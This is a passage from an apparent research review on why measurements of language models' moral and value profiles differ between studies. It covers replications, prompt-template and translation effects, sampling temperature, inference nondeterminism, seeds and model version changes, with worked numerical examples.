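It is also uncertain whether reasoning explains o1-mini's original answers. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* tested OpenAI's models on dilemmas about self-driving cars and found that o1-mini had an extremely strong preference for saving larger groups. The full o1 is also a reasoning model, but its answers followed the same pattern as GPT-4o's. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim describe GPT-4, which is not a reasoning model, as "outright utilitarian" in the trolley problem and similar dilemmas. Both results suggest that o1-mini's answers may have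 been peculiar to that model.

### Other direct replications

Few researchers seem to have directly repeated someone else's published moral or value result on language models. The closest match between an original and its repetition is in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025). It repeated part of a study by Kazuhiro Takemoto based on the Moral Machine, an experiment about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Oh and Demberg ran Llama-2-7B-chat with the same settings and the same procedure for generating 50,000 scenarios as Takemoto, and got virtually identical results. Because the model is open-weight, no unannounced update could have changed it between the two studies.

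Oh and Demberg then replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", and almost all of Llama 2's apparent preferences reversed. They traced this to an imbalance in the scenarios. For example, the option that counted as favouring the larger group came first in about three quarters of the relevant pairs. A model that always picked the first option would therefore seem to favour larger groups, and one that always picked the second would seem to favour smaller ones. With the new labels, Llama 2 nearly always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer. The rerun with the original labels had therefore reproduced both the original finding and the flaw that produced much of it. When Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 still showed preferences, but these differed substantially from the ones Takemoto had reported on many of the dimensions.

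Dillion and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios and human ratings. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues put 30 of these scenarios into a common format, collected new ratings from 374 people and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and found a correlation of 0.97. When they changed the meaning of each scenario by altering a few words, the correlation fell to 0.46. People rated cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" at −2.94 on a scale from −4 to 4, and "to shave him" at 0.48. GPT-4o mini, which they also tested, gave −3.90 and −3.82. The agreement with people was reproducible, but it did not show that the models judged the acts as people do.

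A retest can also confirm a finding for one model and show that it does not extend to others. *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (2026) retested three effects of ethical instructions that an earlier study by Fukui found in a Llama model's Japanese answers. All three recurred in that model. None of the three other models, which included GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed the full pattern. Sonnet partly showed one effect in Japanese.

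## Experiments that change the prompt template

An experiment that changes only the template can separate the template's effect from the other differences between studies. In two earlier examples, reversing the options of a political question turned text-davinci-003 from "strongly conservative" to "strongly liberal", and describing the trolley problem instead of only naming it raised GPT-4o's Yes rate from 14% to 100%. Other experiments found much smaller effects, so it matters which edits change a profile.

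### Tests with correct answers

Researchers first measured template effects using accuracy tests. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes FormatSpread, developed by Sclar and colleagues, as changing only features that don't affect a prompt's meaning, such as separators, capital letters and spacing. According to *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), such changes shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. The same paper found that changing the separator between the solved examples in a prompt shifted accuracy by 30 points.

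Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity to the template comes from the scoring. They gave seven models 12 templates each. Under the usual scoring, which compares the probabilities of fixed answer labels, Gemma 2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90%. When a second model instead read each full answer and judged whether it meant the same as the correct one, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across templates fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5.

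This explanation only partly applies to value questionnaires. Better parsing can recover a rating that a model gives within a sentence, which raises the valid-answer rate. It can't help when a model picks 2 under one template and 4 under another, because neither rating is the correct answer.

### Paraphrases, reversed labels and punctuation

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models the MFQ-30 and two tests of prejudice, the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory and the Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale. The models ranged from Gemma 3 with one billion parameters to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt contained one item, and each model answered every item five times at its default temperature.

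They then made three changes, one at a time. They paraphrased the items, listed the answer options in reverse order (each option kept its number), or ended the prompt with "Your answer?" instead of "Your answer:". For each change, they measured the share of answers that stayed the same. Averaging their published figures over the 17 models gives these percentages:

| Unchanged answers | Sexism | MFQ-30 | Racism |
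|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased items | 57 | 63 | 62 |
| Reversed options | 65 | 58 | 62 |
| Changed punctuation | 92 | 88 | 89 |

Parsing errors can't explain much of this, since a manual check found that the program had read at least 98% of each model's answers correctly.

Jung and colleagues conclude that reliability is acceptable under paraphrase but drops when the options are reversed. The averages don't show this contrast, which comes from using a different standard for each change. People hardly react to reversed options, so the standard there was 100% consistency. A paraphrase can alter the meaning slightly, so they compared the models with 144 people who answered both versions and also changed some of their answers. Most models fell within the human range. That range is a fair standard for judging a model, but it doesn't help someone comparing two studies, because a paraphrase still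 changed more than a third of the answers to the MFQ-30.

Some of the changed answers come from random sampling. Punctuation should hardly matter, so the share of answers that change with it roughly indicates how many. On the MFQ-30, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 67% of its answers when only the punctuation changed, 62% when the items were paraphrased, and 62% when the options were reversed, so the edits themselves may have had little effect. Qwen 2.5 72B kept 97% with new punctuation but only 56% with paraphrased items and 47% with reversed options, so the template clearly affected its answers.

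### From single answers to scale scores

The share of unchanged answers does not show how far a foundation score moves. Suppose 40% of answers move by one label. If each change is equally likely to be up or down, the changes partly cancel, and the mean of six items typically moves by √(0.4/6) ≈ 0.26 points. If all the changes are upward, the score rises by 0.4 points, and adding more items of the same kind would not reduce the shift.

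Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, measured whole scales in six open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, using one item per prompt. They calculated each score as Σk·pₖ, where pₖ is the probability the model assigned to each digit k from 1 to 6, so the scores did not depend on random sampling. They also tested a reversed version, in which 1 was the highest rating and 6 the lowest, and converted its scores back to the original direction.

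For a small version of Gemma 4 (E4B), the care total was 34.7 out of 36 in the normal order and 33.0 averaged over both orders, so the reversed order must have given about 31.3. The difference between the two orders, divided by six, is about 0.6 points for care and, by the same calculation, about 0.5 for fairness.

They also compared each model's five scores x with the averages μ of 1,282 Norwegians, using the squared Mahalanobis distance

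d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the human scores. A gap counts for less in directions where people themselves differ widely. Reversing the scale roughly halved the distance, from 5.42 to 2.80 for Gemma 4 and from 8.98 to 4.42 for Qwen3-14B. Andersen and Dichas had no way to tell which order is closer to the model's "actual" profile, so they report the midpoint. They note that this removes the bias only if it is equally strong in both directions.

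The two check items, which most studies of language models don't use for screening, showed that Qwen3-8B's answers depended on the order of the scale. The model had a 99% probability of passing both items with the normal scale and 30% with the reversed one, as if it favored a particular digit regardless of what the digit meant. When the prompt told it to answer as a Norwegian survey respondent, the probability with the reversed scale rose to about 98%. The number of scorable answers also depended on the template. When Andersen and Dichas sent many items at once, Gemma 4 gave readable ratings for 27 of 32 items in the normal order and 19 in the reversed order, while the three Qwen models gave none.

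Their evidence for stability is weaker than it looks. The order of the five foundations stayed similar when they changed the words just before the answer, for example from "Answer:" to "Number:", but they report this only for Qwen2.5-1.5B and NorMistral-7B, which both fail the attention check. The Qwen model rated most items 5 regardless of content. The small remaining differences between the foundations' scores can keep the same order under every template even if they have nothing to do with morality.

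### Judging everyday conflicts

A much larger experiment used stories instead of questionnaire items. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models decided whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, or gave no verdict. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrote the posts in several ways:

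- surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one;
- point-of-view edits retold the conflict in the first or third person, without the forum's vocabulary;
- persuasion edits added a remark such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here".

The study also changed the instructions on a smaller set of posts. In one version, the model had to explain its view before giving its verdict instead of after. In another, the same instructions appeared in the system prompt instead of the user's message. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed. Its first column gives the percentage of posts on which three identical runs disagreed.

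| | Identical runs | Surface | Point of view | Explanation first | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 21 | 39 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2 | 7.1 | 22.8 | 13 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4 | 8.2 | 27.0 | 27 | 19 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.8 | 7.6 | 30.2 | 30 | 21 |
| All four | 8.3 | 7.5 | 24.3 | 22.8 | 22.5 |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat surface edits as no worse than noise, but the first column overstates the noise for this comparison. It counts a post if any of three runs disagreed, while they compared each edited post only once with the majority verdict. If a model switches between two verdicts, a single rerun would differ from the majority at only a third to two thirds of the first column's rate, or on about 3% to 5.5% of posts. Surface edits therefore probably have a small effect of their own, most clearly for GPT-4.1.

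The point-of-view effect is real, but its name is misleading because most of the effect appears without any change of narrator. The original posts are already in the first person, but retelling them in the first person still changed 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person retelling. The more likely causes are the loss of the forum's vocabulary and the new closing question, "Am I at fault?" The paper also mentions evaluation prompts tailored to each format, which could contribute.

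A model that explains before giving its verdict bases the verdict on the considerations it has just written down, instead of fitting an explanation to a verdict it has already given. When they explained first, the models more often blamed everyone or no one (20.5% of verdicts, up from 15.2%). Most questionnaire studies forbid explanations, so a study that allows the model to reason before rating may obtain a different profile.

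Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's claim that instructions matter more than content needs some caution, because some of the instability they found under new instructions comes from how they selected their sample. They tested the instructions on a sample in which GPT-4.1 had originally assigned each of the four kinds of blame equally often. Half of the sample were therefore posts where the model had blamed everyone or no one, and these verdicts change most easily. In the full set, more than half of all verdicts blamed the other party, which is the most stable category.

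With no instructions, 55% of verdicts differed from the original ones. Part of that 55% may be sorting error, because in this condition a model had to sort free-form advice into the five categories, and two human annotators agreed on only 66% of such cases.

### The same questionnaire in other languages

Translation changes every word of the template but is meant to preserve its meaning. Aksoy used official translations of the MFQ-2 and machine-translated instructions that native speakers had checked. The table shows the languages with the lowest and highest average scores, on a scale from 1 to 5.

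| | GPT-3.5 Turbo, lowest | highest | GPT-4o mini, lowest | highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 3.60 Arabic | 4.99 French, Russian | 3.92 Arabic | 4.95 Japanese |
| Equality | 2.11 Spanish | 3.14 Russian | 2.37 Spanish | 3.46 Arabic |
| Proportionality | 2.62 Arabic | 4.77 Russian | 3.48 Spanish | 4.55 Japanese |
| Loyalty | 2.46 Spanish | 4.40 Russian | 3.21 Chinese, Spanish | 3.92 English |
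| Authority | 2.43 Spanish | 4.49 Russian | 3.41 French | 4.04 Japanese |
| Purity | 2.74 Spanish | 3.92 Russian | 2.72 Chinese | 3.85 Farsi |

Sampling variation can't explain such gaps, since each language had 100 runs and the standard deviations for these two models were at most 0.44. Changing the language moves GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores by up to two points, which is as large as any difference between published studies of one model.

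Much of the difference between languages is in the overall level of the ratings. GPT-3.5 Turbo's six scores average 4.29 in Russian and 2.77 in Spanish. Subtracting each profile's mean shrinks the gap on authority from 2.06 points to 0.54. Care ranks first in every language for both models, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's Russian and Spanish profiles correlate at about 0.74. Spanish has the lowest overall level for both models, which suggests that something in the Spanish wording, perhaps the translated answer labels, lowers all ratings. Aksoy interprets the differences as cultural, but the experiment can't separate the effect of a language's moral culture from the effect of how a model uses the answer labels in that language.

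*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) also gave the MFQ to models in several languages, averaging over multiple prompt versions. Farid, Lin and colleagues describe high care scores in most languages, lower loyalty in Russian and a rise in purity in Hindi. They include these profiles only for completeness and warn that questionnaire answers may be sensitive to prompting. They also note that the figure and its description still come from an earlier set of languages. The low Russian loyalty score is therefore weak evidence against Aksoy's high one, especially as the models and questionnaires differ.

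The main experiments concern moral judgments, which also vary by language. The models' agreement with human answers, measured by the F1 score (1 is perfect), was 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Native speakers wrote and judged the dilemmas, so translation errors can't explain this gap. But a model that understands Hindi less well would also score lower in Hindi, whatever its values.

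### Why some profiles hold up and others reverse

The size of the effect depends a good deal on the kind of edit. Edits that leave both the question and the way to answer it intact, such as changes to punctuation or a trivial detail, have small effects. Effects are large when an edit changes how a model has to answer, by altering the order, numbering or language of the labels or the position of the explanation. Paraphrases of questionnaire items are harder to classify. They change many individual answers, but Jung and colleagues' figures give no evidence that the changes run in one direction, so averages may change less.

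The model's size explains less. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that larger models in a series are less sensitive, and that instruction-tuned models are less sensitive than base models. However, the second result comes from tests with correct answers, and the MFQ-30 results look less consistent. With reversed options, Llama 3.1 8B keeps 40% of its answers and the 70B version keeps 72%, but Qwen 2.5 7B keeps 45% and the 72B version only 47%. Under paraphrase, Gemma 3 12B keeps 41% of its answers, the lowest share of all 17 models, while the 1B version keeps 62%.

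Newer models may be somewhat steadier. GPT-4o mini's scores vary by 0.94 points across languages on average, compared with 1.63 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But a model's consistency can depend on what is changed. GPT-4.1 is the most consistent of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's four models across identical runs and retellings, but the least consistent when the instructions move to the system prompt. Four reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, still changed 19.4% of their verdicts on the sample used for testing instructions. Newer models have since replaced all the closed models in these experiments, so the size of the effect today is uncertain.

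The choice of outcome probably accounts for much of the remaining disagreement. Studies that count changed answers find a lot of instability, while studies that correlate averaged profiles, such as Huang and colleagues' work with the PVQ, find little. Both findings can be right about the same model, because averaging removes changes that go in random directions and correlation is unaffected by a shift that changes all scores equally. Neither removes a bias that raises some foundations more than others. Jung and colleagues' published tables do not give scale scores for each template, but their code and data are public, so someone could calculate how much of the instability remains after averaging.

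### Stable scores and valid scores

Even a profile that stays the same under every template is valid only if it also helps predict what the model does elsewhere. Jung and colleagues tested this by giving the models practical tasks: writing reference letters for men and women, recommending neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and advising on moral dilemmas. They then checked whether models with higher test scores also showed more of the corresponding behaviour.

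Jung and colleagues found that the models' test scores did not match their behaviour. Models that rejected prejudiced statements more firmly tended to show more bias in their letters and recommendations, so the correlations for sexism and racism were negative. The correlations for the moral foundations were negative or weakly positive. The scores did relate to each other as they do in people, with sexism and racism correlating at 0.47, so the tests looked sound before they were compared with behaviour.

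The results for racism and morality are open to other explanations. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, recommended equally good neighbourhoods to both groups, and larger models tended to show a bigger gap. A small model may have too little information about neighbourhoods to tell them apart. On the moral dilemmas, the models barely differed. They gave advice in line with fairness in 59% to 71% of cases, and the standard deviation between runs of one model reached 8 points, so even a valid questionnaire could hardly have predicted their order. The coding is also debatable, because it counts advice to confront a friend who refuses to shower as endorsing purity.

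Song and colleagues provide stronger evidence on Schwartz's values. Two versions of the PVQ agreed with each other far better than either agreed with the probabilities that models assigned to value-laden replies. In all eight models, power ranked higher in the replies than in the 40-item questionnaire, and hedonism ranked lower. People's questionnaire scores predicted which replies they found similar to their own thinking, which suggests that the replies measure values at least partly.

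Telling models to play a role widened the gap between their questionnaire scores and their replies. When Song and colleagues told models to answer as, say, an older or a right-wing person, scores on the 40-item PVQ shifted in roughly the same direction as the differences between real groups, with an average cosine similarity of 0.60 (1 means the same direction, 0 no relation). The average similarity for the replies was −0.03.

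Song and colleagues' explanation is that models recognize what an item measures, and the evidence for this is stronger for personality than for values. When they rewrote the items to make what was being measured less obvious, the share of variance in item scores explained by the intended trait fell from 49% to 24% for a personality questionnaire. For the PVQ, which measures values, it fell only from 53% to 43%, and that drop could be due to chance (p = 0.078).

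Whatever the cause, averaging over more templates would not close this gap. Song and colleagues had already averaged the questionnaire scores over both directions of the answer scale. Their measure is limited to the probabilities of ready-made replies, and a model's freely written answers could match its questionnaire profile better or worse.

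## Experiments that change the sampling settings

Two researchers who use the same prompt template can still publish different scores, because each also chooses a temperature, a number of runs and a rule for combining the runs into one score. Published MFQ studies have used temperatures from 0 to 1.2.

### One item, two honest scores

The formula for temperature T, which appeared above with the text-davinci-003 results, uses the model's scores for the possible next tokens. An equivalent version needs only the tokens' probabilities pᵢ at temperature 1:

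pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σₖ pₖ^(1/T).

At T = 0.5, for example, one squares each probability and divides by the sum of the squares.

Suppose that at temperature 1 a model answers an item with 5 in 40% of runs, 4 in 35% and 1 in 25%. The mean answer is 0.40 × 5 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.25 × 1 = 3.65. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares each probability, giving 0.1600, 0.1225 and 0.0625, and then rescales them to sum to 1. The new shares are 46.4%, 35.5% and 18.1%, and the mean rises to 3.92.

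| Temperature | Share of 5 | Share of 4 | Share of 1 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36.7% | 34.3% | 29.0% | 3.50 |
| 1 | 40.0% | 35.0% | 25.0% | 3.65 |
| 0.5 | 46.4% | 35.5% | 18.1% | 3.92 |
| 0.1 | 78.6% | 20.7% | 0.7% | 4.76 |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 5.00 |

A paper that averages many runs at temperature 1 would report 3.65 for this item, and a paper that uses temperature 0 would report 5. A third paper that takes the majority vote of runs at temperature 1 could also report 5. All three scores would be correct for the method used. If all six items of a foundation behaved like this, the foundation's score would differ by 1.35 points between the first two papers, and extra runs would not reduce the difference. If only one item did, the difference would be 0.23 points.

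The majority vote is also unstable when two labels are nearly tied. With 100 runs at temperature 1, the vote on this item would come out as 4 instead of 5 about a quarter of the time, while the mean would typically move by only 0.16. But the mean doesn't show how the answers are distributed. *JudgeMoE* (2026) gives the example of a scale from 1 to 3, on which a respondent who always answers 2 has the same mean as one who answers 1 and 3 equally often.

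Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this can bias the result. In his example, a model answers true/false questions, and its probability of being right varies evenly across questions from 1/3 to 1. At temperature 1, it gets 2/3 of the answers right on average. At temperature 0, it always gives the more likely answer, so it gets 3/4 of the questions right. He recommends averaging several answers per question or, if the provider reveals next-token probabilities, calculating the expected score directly.

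*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) takes the opposite view, that sampling variation is irrelevant to what a psychological test of a model measures. The disagreement is partly about what a profile should describe. Chatbot users normally get sampled answers, so the mean score at the temperature they use describes what they encounter, while the temperature-0 score describes the model's most probable answers. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), language models graded other models' work, and the mean of their possible ratings was more accurate than the most probable rating in 92 of 120 comparisons. This supports using the mean for value profiles only indirectly, because a value questionnaire has no correct answers.

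### Why temperature 0 can still give different answers

On a shared server, identical requests often produce different text even at temperature 0, which should make the output identical. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, September 2025).

The cause starts with floating-point arithmetic, in which computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of additions can change the result. For instance, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

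To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. The software divides up the additions differently depending on how many requests are in the batch, which changes their order, and the researcher can't control how many other people are using the server. When Thinking Machines Lab replaced the relevant software routines with ones that always add in the same order, all 1,000 texts were identical. A common explanation is that a graphics processor (GPU) performs many calculations in parallel and the order depends on which one finishes first. Thinking Machines Lab argues that this is mostly wrong for language models, since repeating the same matrix multiplication on a GPU gives exactly the same result every time.

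Mixture-of-experts models add another source of variation. They send each token through only a few of their subnetworks, and *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that this routing can depend on server load and tiny numerical differences. Even researchers with their own hardware may not match each other exactly, because work summarized in *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) found that the type and number of GPUs and the precision of the stored numbers also change outputs at temperature 0.

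The effect of such small differences on a questionnaire depends on how often they change a rating. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts 50 times alongside other prompts and recorded the token probabilities. About 90% of these varied by less than 0.01 percentage points, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5 points. The variation was negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 and noticeable between about 0.1 and 0.9. This pattern follows from the formula for temperature. If one other token has nearly all the remaining probability, a small change δ in the gap between the two tokens' scores changes the first token's probability p by about p(1 − p)δ, which is about 25 times larger at p = 0.5 than at p = 0.99.

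In the worked item, a rating of 5 leads a rating of 4 by five percentage points, so only unusually large numerical noise could reverse them. A reversal would change the foundation's score by a sixth of a point. Most ratings are also less likely to diverge than long texts because the model gives them in its first token or two. The 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens" and eight with "New York City". A model that explains its view before giving a rating has many more chances to diverge.

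Repeating value questions at temperature 0 confirms that the effect is usually small. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models 224 dilemmas with two acceptable options, such as a more obedient and a more independent one, and asked each question 30 or 50 times. Every model's repeated answers agreed at least 91.7% of the time, and the median was about 99.5%. Six models never changed an answer. The repeats therefore added very little information. Didenko and colleagues calculate that a typical model's thousands of answers were equivalent to about 227 independent ones, roughly one per dilemma.

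### What a seed does and does not fix

A seed is the number from which a computer generates its "random" numbers. With the same seed, the software makes the same draws, so a researcher can repeat a run at a temperature above 0. At temperature 0 the software makes no random draws, so the seed makes no difference.

In the worked item, the software could draw a number between 0 and 1 and return 5 if it falls below 0.40, 4 if it falls between 0.40 and 0.75, and 1 otherwise. A seed fixes the number but not the boundaries, which come from the model's probabilities. If the number is 0.3999 and numerical noise moves the first boundary from 0.4000 to 0.3998, the answer changes from 5 to 4. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that seeds deal with sampling randomness, while preventing numerical differences requires software whose results don't depend on the batch. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect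 Model Weight Exfiltration*, thousands of requests to OpenAI's API with fixed seeds still diverged, though only at a small number of token positions.

Fixing the seed also doesn't make a run representative. A quarter of seeds would give a rating of 1 on the worked item, and a researcher who happened to pick one of them could repeat that result indefinitely. Averaging over many seeds reduces the error that comes from relying on one.

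Researchers who run an open-weight model themselves can get both kinds of repeatability. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode that combines fixed-order arithmetic with a seed for each request but runs about 34% slower on average. According to Didenko and colleagues, providers' hosted APIs do not guarantee such repeatability.

### Ten runs of the MFQ-30

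*Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) provides the most useful data on how much sampling changes moral foundations scores. The researchers gave 15 models each of the 30 items ten times at temperature 0.1, with one item per prompt. They did this both without a persona and with each of 100 personas, which were short descriptions of a character the model had to play.

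The first five columns below give the scores without a persona for eight of the models. The last column gives the standard deviation of repeated answers to the same item, averaged over all items and personas. Costa and colleagues publish the inverse of this average, which they call moral robustness.

| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | Spread of repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
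| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.50 | 3.83 | 1.83 | 2.17 | 2.00 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.25 | 4.55 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5.00 | 4.73 | 2.98 | 3.18 | 3.32 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.35 | 4.97 | 2.82 | 2.90 | 1.97 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 4.42 | 4.28 | 2.26 | 2.35 | 1.83 | 0.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.17 | 4.22 | 2.62 | 2.67 | 2.07 | 0.23 |
| Grok 4 | 3.97 | 4.32 | 2.55 | 2.53 | 1.27 | 0.30 |
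| DeepSeek V3 | 4.57 | 4.72 | 2.95 | 3.20 | 2.55 | 0.31 |

Even DeepSeek V3, the least consistent of the 15 models, varies little once its answers are averaged. If its items all vary about equally, the standard deviation of a foundation score is 0.31/√6 ≈ 0.13 points for a single run and 0.31/√60 ≈ 0.04 for an average of ten runs. The true figures are higher if a few items account for most of the variation, but even twice the ten-run figure would be far below the half-point shifts that reversing the answer scale caused in a small Gemma model. Personas also affected ratings more than sampling did. The standard deviation of a typical item's average rating across personas was 0.66 to 1.04, depending on the model.

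Costa and colleagues report much larger uncertainties for the scores without a persona, up to 1.00 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's fairness score. They describe these as standard errors across repeated runs, but ten runs on a scale from 0 to 5 can't produce a standard error above 0.83. The numbers fit the spread between items instead. For example, five items rated 4 and one rated 3, with no variation between runs, would give exactly Claude Haiku 4.5's fairness score of 3.83 ± 0.17. A reader who took these figures as variation between runs would greatly overestimate the sampling noise.

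The spread depends on the temperature, and 0.1 is low. For five OpenAI models, Costa and colleagues used the probabilities of the six digits to calculate how consistent the answers would be at temperatures from 0.3 to 1.3. The answers became less consistent as the temperature rose, but the models' ranking by consistency stayed the same. The calculation agreed well with 50 actual runs at temperatures of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2. Their graph shows the spread, not the foundation scores, but they have published the digit probabilities, so someone could calculate how the average profiles change with temperature.

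### Twenty-two models at several temperatures

Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, compared more models and more settings, but used psychological tests that don't measure values. They gave 22 models 11 inventories in Russian, covering personality, aggression, attachment, anxiety and depression. They planned three runs at each of four temperature settings (the default, 0, 0.1 and 1), but 17 models have results for only three settings and the other five for only two.

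The study measured stability with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. Averaged over all scales, the coefficient ranged from 7% for GigaChat to 34% for DeepSeek-V4. Personality inventories such as the BFI-2 and 16PF were very stable, and depression and anxiety scales were the least stable.

These percentages combine the effect of temperature with ordinary variation between runs, which seems to account for much of them. The five models with two settings were tested only at the default temperature and at 1. These may be the same, since four of the five are OpenAI models and 1 has been the usual default in OpenAI's API. Yet their coefficients average 21%, compared with 20% for the models with three settings. The two groups contain different models, so this comparison is only suggestive.

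The coefficient also exaggerates instability on scales where models score close to zero. For n scores that can't be negative, its maximum is √n, which it reaches only if all but one of the scores are zero. GPT-5.4 mini's highest coefficient is 300%, the maximum for its nine runs, and GPT-5.5's is 245%, the maximum for its six. Each model therefore had a scale on which only one run scored above zero. Fedorinina and colleagues warn about low averages but attribute only some of the extreme values to them. Most moral foundations scores are well above zero, so these percentages should not be applied to the MFQ-30.

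### Direct comparisons of temperatures

Studies that change only the temperature mostly find small effects on averages. Didenko and colleagues repeated their dilemmas with 11 models at the temperature each developer recommends and found no significant difference from temperature 0 for any model. The models' ranking also barely changed, with rank correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 on the two value dimensions. The test could have missed small shifts, since each dimension had only 112 dilemmas. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) found that ratings stayed largely stable between temperatures of 0.2 and 2.0, although the format of the answers became more variable. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) reports stable averages and spreads across three temperatures when models answered as survey respondents.

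In older work, by contrast, GPT-3's emphasis on most values changed with temperature, according to the survey *Humanizing LLMs* (2025). One likely reason for the difference is that post-training makes models more certain of their answers. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) inferred values from ten free-text answers per question at temperature 0.9 and found that alignment training made those values more consistent. Costa and colleagues also think that post-training determines how consistent a model is, because differences between models were almost entirely associated with the developer and not at all with size.

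According to the formula, temperature has little effect on an item when the model is nearly certain of its answer. If a model gives one of two labels a probability of 99% at temperature 1, that label has a probability of 99.99% at temperature 0.5 and 91% at temperature 2. By contrast, the worked item, which has three competitive labels, moves by more than a point.

### Where sampling effects stay large

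Averaging over items and runs removes most random variation. For recent models, the variation that remains probably explains only a few hundredths of a point of the disagreement between two MFQ-30 profiles that each rest on ten or more runs. Averaging does not remove the difference between the mean answer and the most probable answer. That difference partly cancels if some item scores rise and others fall at temperature 0, but a foundation's score can still shift if several of its items have skewed answer distributions. The effect of temperature can also depend on the prompt. Gemini Pro's PVQ profile was stable across temperatures under one prompt but not under another.

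Small random errors can also determine which group a model is labeled as nearest to. PaLM was closer to Korean conservatives than to Korean moderates by 0.033, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.04 estimated for one foundation score from ten runs of DeepSeek V3. When a result is based on a single item, such as a trolley dilemma, averaging over items cannot reduce the random error.

Temperature has its largest effect on statistics that divide by the spread between runs. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) had models stand in for participants in psychology experiments and calculated effect sizes, which divide the difference between two groups by the variation within them. At temperatures of 0.1 and 0.5, 12 effect sizes exceeded 4.0 and the largest was 21.6, while none in the human studies exceeded 2.0. The low temperature had shrunk the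 variation within groups, so even modest differences produced very large effect sizes. In three cases, changing the temperature turned a significant positive effect into a significant negative one. A low temperature would also inflate t-values calculated across runs, such as those in Hadar-Shoval and colleagues' heatmap of value profiles.

Researchers can't always remove these differences by agreeing on one temperature. Fedorinina and colleagues could not set the temperature to 0 for some models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.5, so anyone using the same services would be unable to test those models with the temperature-0 procedure that Abdulhai and colleagues used for GPT-3.

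## Model changes between and within versions

Two studies of an unchanged model can disagree because they used different prompts or sampling settings. They can also disagree because the model changed between them, and outsiders can see some kinds of change more easily than others.

| Change | Example | What an outside researcher can detect |
|---|---|---|
| New generation | GPT-4 to GPT-5 | The name changes. Sending the same prompts to both models shows how the answers differ. |
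| New snapshot in the same family | gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 to gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | The date in the name changes. The same comparison works while both snapshots are online. |
| Moved alias | "gpt-4o" starts pointing to a newer snapshot | The requested name stays the same. OpenAI's API reports which snapshot answered, but a chat app may not. |
| Serving-layer change | a new filter in front of gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | No name changes. Repeated measurements can reveal the change but usually not its cause. |

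### New generations

In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave 116 of the Moral Foundations Vignettes to 21 models from six companies. The models rated one vignette per request, from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong"). All of them got the same prompt, so prompt wording can't explain their disagreements.

On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than a representative sample of Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity less harshly. The largest gap was on loyalty. Kirgis then mapped the models and the human average in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which profiles differ most. Larger and newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were further from the human average than smaller and older ones.

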